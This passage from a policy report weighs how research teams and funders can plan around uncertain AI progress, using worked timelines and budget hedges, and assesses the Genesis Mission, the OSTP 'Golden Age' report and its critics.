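In the middle column, for example, the compressible work shrinks from 36 months to nine after two years. The team that waits therefore finishes after 57 months, made up of 24 months of waiting, 24 of fixed-duration work and nine of compressible work.

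The choice between the first two plans depends almost entirely on the forecast. Waiting is three months faster if AI halves the work every year and two years slower if AI progress stalls, and someone who gave a stall a 25% chance instead of 15% would probably start now. Choosing the third plan doesn't require a forecast. It is never slower than starting with frozen tools, and it is always exactly two years faster than waiting, because the team does its fixed-duration work during the two years the waiting team spends idle. The team still needs a forecast for its budget, since the compressible work could take anywhere from no time to 36 months.

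### When the order cannot be reversed

Sometimes the compressible work has to come first. A company has to design a drug before it can start a two-year trial, and an ocean sensor needs software before it can record anything. If all 36 months of compressible work must come before the fixed-duration work, the best plan is usually to start now and keep switching to better tools. The project then takes 60 months if AI stops improving, about 43 if AI halves the work every year, and 48 if the remaining work disappears at the end of year two. Waiting two years to start takes 84, 57 and 48 months in the same three cases, so it ties only in the last one.

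Usually only part of the compressible work has to come first, and the team should find out how small that part is. If 12 of the 36 months must come first and the other 24 can follow, the project takes 60, 39 or 36 months. Before the first visit, the kidney team needs software that stores each patient's results safely, but it doesn't need software to clean or analyse them until years later.

The team can also make early choices that keep its later options open. An ocean sensor that stores raw readings, rather than only daily averages, lets later software process them again. A drug company can apply for approvals and find hospitals while it is still designing the molecule. It can also start recording how untreated patients fare, although regulators may still require a comparison group studied at the same time as the treated patients.

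Rushing into fixed-duration work is also risky, because a team that discovers after two years that it measured the wrong thing has to start again. A short pilot with a few patients or one sensor is worth the delay when the team is unsure what to measure, but less so when it is only unsure how to analyse the data.

### Other hedges and how they fail

A budget that can move between staff and computing lets a team take advantage of whatever AI turns out to do well. Moving money from staff to computing is much easier than moving it back, though. A team can spend an unfilled post's salary on AI next month, but if the AI disappoints, finding and training someone to fill the post might take a year. It is safer to move money from posts that are already empty, and only one year's worth at a time.

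Data and instruments can outlast the plan that funded them, as the Protein Data Bank did. But a later project can't use a data set if patients agreed only to the original study, or if nobody recorded when the laboratory changed its equipment. Kratsios and Vought note that researchers routinely abandon failed experiments and records of laboratory procedure because they aren't paid to preserve them. In the kidney study, five person-months of a data manager's time would cost about $40,000, roughly 3% of the budget. The team should also ask for broad consent at the first visit, because asking later means tracing 300 people.

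Short renewable milestones limit how far a project can drift before someone checks it, but they work only if the funder decides on renewals quickly. IFP reports that researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant. With a wait that long, a team on a 24-month grant would have to apply for the next one in month four, before it had learned much. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies for more small grants with applications of a few pages and an answer within a month, and Kratsios cites a private programme that answered in 48 hours.

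Every plan that counts on AI needs a fallback in case AI progress stalls, and the fallback usually fails because nobody has checked whether it is feasible. If a team did its fixed-duration work first and budgeted nine months for the rest, expecting AI to make it four times faster, a stall would leave it with 36 months of work. Finishing on time would take four times as many people, and the team couldn't find them. It could do only a quarter of the work in nine months, so the plan should identify in advance which quarter answers the main question.

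The last hedge is to keep people trained. Kratsios cites the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser in the 1970s. None succeeded from published papers alone, and everyone who built a working laser had spent time with someone who had already built one. A skill that a laboratory stops using may therefore be hard to recover from its records. A team can maintain the skill by doing a sample of the work by hand. If AI cuts a job to a third of its old time, doing every tenth case by hand raises the total to 40% of the old time, and it also lets the team check how often the AI is wrong. This hedge fails if the trained people leave, or if the team spends years practising something nobody will need.

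For the kidney study, the statistician's reserve, the frozen samples and the data manager would cost $157,000 in total. If AI cut the compressible work to a third, the team would save $332,000, enough to pay for all three with $175,000 left over.

### Should funders buy instruments instead of ideas?

Funders can hedge in a way that single teams can't, by paying for equipment that many projects share. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by someone who works in philanthropy, argues for this approach. If AI makes hypotheses easier to generate, the capacity to test them becomes the scarce resource. Testing can require electron microscopes that cost tens of millions of dollars, or synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for studying materials and can cost billions. Such a machine is a safer purchase than a research project because it can test many hypotheses,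 including ones nobody has thought of yet. Companies rarely build these machines for general use, because they are expensive to build, cheap to run and have more capacity than any one organisation needs.

The essay points to astronomy and particle physics, which already have more theories than they can test. Researchers in both fields meet every several years to agree on which telescopes or accelerators to build next. The author expects other experimental sciences to end up in the same position.

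The argument is good, but buying an instrument still assumes that people will keep needing its kind of measurement. A $20 million machine that lasts ten years and tests 5,000 samples a year costs $400 a sample before running costs. If a model learned to predict four-fifths of the results, the machine would test 1,000 samples a year at $2,000 each. Something like this happened with ordinary protein structures after AlphaFold. AI-guided search can also reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question. Demand for testing may still grow overall, but before buying a machine, a funder should ask which of its results a model could soon predict.

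The safest instruments to fund measure things no model has good data on and serve several fields. Instruments that take six or seven years to build are riskier, because the funder has to guess what scientists will want to measure in 2033. Instruments should also be easy to connect to each other. Kratsios reports that scientists who try to automate a laboratory spend months getting machines from different manufacturers to communicate, and the memo asks agencies to use their buying power to get open interfaces and standard data formats. These cost little and let the laboratory replace one part without replacing everything.

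Kratsios and Vought largely accept the case for infrastructure. They tell agencies to stop treating infrastructure funding as whatever is left over after research grants, and they single out mid-scale instruments as historically underfunded. They also want agencies to pay to run shared facilities, which is sensible because instruments can't be used for tests without technicians.

### The Genesis Mission

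President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the largest government plan built on AI for science, by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific instruments and data with AI models in a single platform. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of US research in ten years, McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics. The think tank CSIS called the goal audacious in *The Genesis Mission*.

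IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* counts $320 million in early awards and a call for proposals worth another $294 million, most of it from the department's ordinary annual budget. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Daily Maverick reports that about 20 agencies are contributing. Some of this may again be existing spending under a new name.

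The stage formula makes doubling research productivity look less extreme than it sounds. AI would have to make half of the work instantaneous, 56% of it ten times faster or 75% of it three times faster. Scientists in the Google survey already reported savings equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.2 times. If Anthropic's economists are right, statisticians and computer scientists could double their speed with existing AI. Laboratories that spend more than half of their time waiting for cells, patients or furnaces could not double theirs even with perfect AI, unless better planning reduced the number of experiments they needed.

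The government may also announce success too early if it counts papers, since AI makes papers easy to produce. Kratsios warns that measures such as papers and citations will become targets that people can game.

### "A New Golden Age" and its critics

Kratsios published the White House report in July 2026 with the budget memo. The report calls for fully funding the Genesis Mission, building automated laboratories and paying for systems that check results as fast as AI produces them. It also recommends moving money from established universities to individual scientists, new kinds of research organisation and partnerships with industry. Agencies had 90 days to submit plans to carry it out, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026).

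The report's critics mostly object to who will control the money. Steven Boykey Sidley, who teaches at the University of Johannesburg, collects some of their reactions in the Daily Maverick. The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel argues that the plan would shift control of research funding from Congress to the president, and calls it "a recipe for burning the existing house down". He also compares it with Nazi policy towards universities in 1933, which Sidley finds a little extreme. The presidents of two professors' and teachers' unions told Higher Ed Dive that research does face serious problems, but that reforms must strengthen scientific independence. *OSTP Vision for Science Is a Golden Age for Corporations*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that companies would benefit most.

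Sidley thinks the reformers also have a real case. Grant competitions use up a surprising share of the value they hand out, and researchers often propose work they have already finished because reviewers penalize uncertainty. Proposing finished work protects researchers from missing deadlines, but the funder learns nothing about how long new work will take.

Siegel's most useful objection for planners is that dead ends and decades of apparently unproductive work are a normal part of science. Reviews designed to catch projects that AI has overtaken could easily lead to the closure of slow projects that are going as they should. Reviewers can avoid this by asking whether the remaining work is still worth its cost, rather than whether the project produced anything this year.

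### Do the government's plans rest on a fragile speed assumption?

Kratsios writes that a new material can take around 20 years to get from the laboratory to use, and that automated laboratories could shorten this by a factor of ten, to about two years. In the battery example, though, scaling up and customer approval took eight of the twelve years, so the project would have been only 1.5 times as fast even if the laboratory work had taken no time.

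In the same chapter, Kratsios describes an obstacle that, if taken seriously, contradicts the tenfold claim. The report lists three things that more intelligence cannot overcome by itself: the wait for experimental evidence, the time it takes cells to grow and people to build machines, and the rules and habits of institutions. It recommends training more skilled technicians and bringing research closer to manufacturing, which would help with the slow stages more than another AI model would.

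Much of what the Genesis Mission buys would be useful however fast AI progresses, so its spending is less vulnerable to a wrong forecast than its goal is.

| What the money buys | If AI progress stalls | If AI progress is very fast |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, well-documented data | Still useful to scientists and to existing models | Worth more, because better models can learn more from it |
| Automated laboratories | Still run more experiments a day than people can | Probably become the bottleneck, so more of them would help |
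| AI models for a single field | Useful for years | A general model may replace them within a year or two |
| AI chips | Useful until they wear out or become outdated | In heavy demand, but newer chips soon outperform them |

An agency that doubts the forecast should therefore put more of its money into the first two rows and keep some small grants. IFP argues that small grants to individual university researchers suit AI-driven science badly, because such work needs computing and engineers that universities lack. That may be right for each project, but a thousand small grants spread the risk over far more assumptions than a national platform does.

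The assumption most likely to fail may be that federal funding will continue, rather than anything about AI. The mission's ten years run to 2035, long after Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) points out that the same administration has proposed deep cuts to research and wants political appointees to be able to end grants that scientists won on merit. A laboratory planning a ten-year series of measurements on federal money should treat the funding as a load-bearing and vulnerable assumption. The signposts to watch are the yearly budget and the wording of the withdrawal clause. The laboratory can shape the outcome by finding a second funder before it needs one, and hedge by deciding now which few stations it would keep running on half the money.
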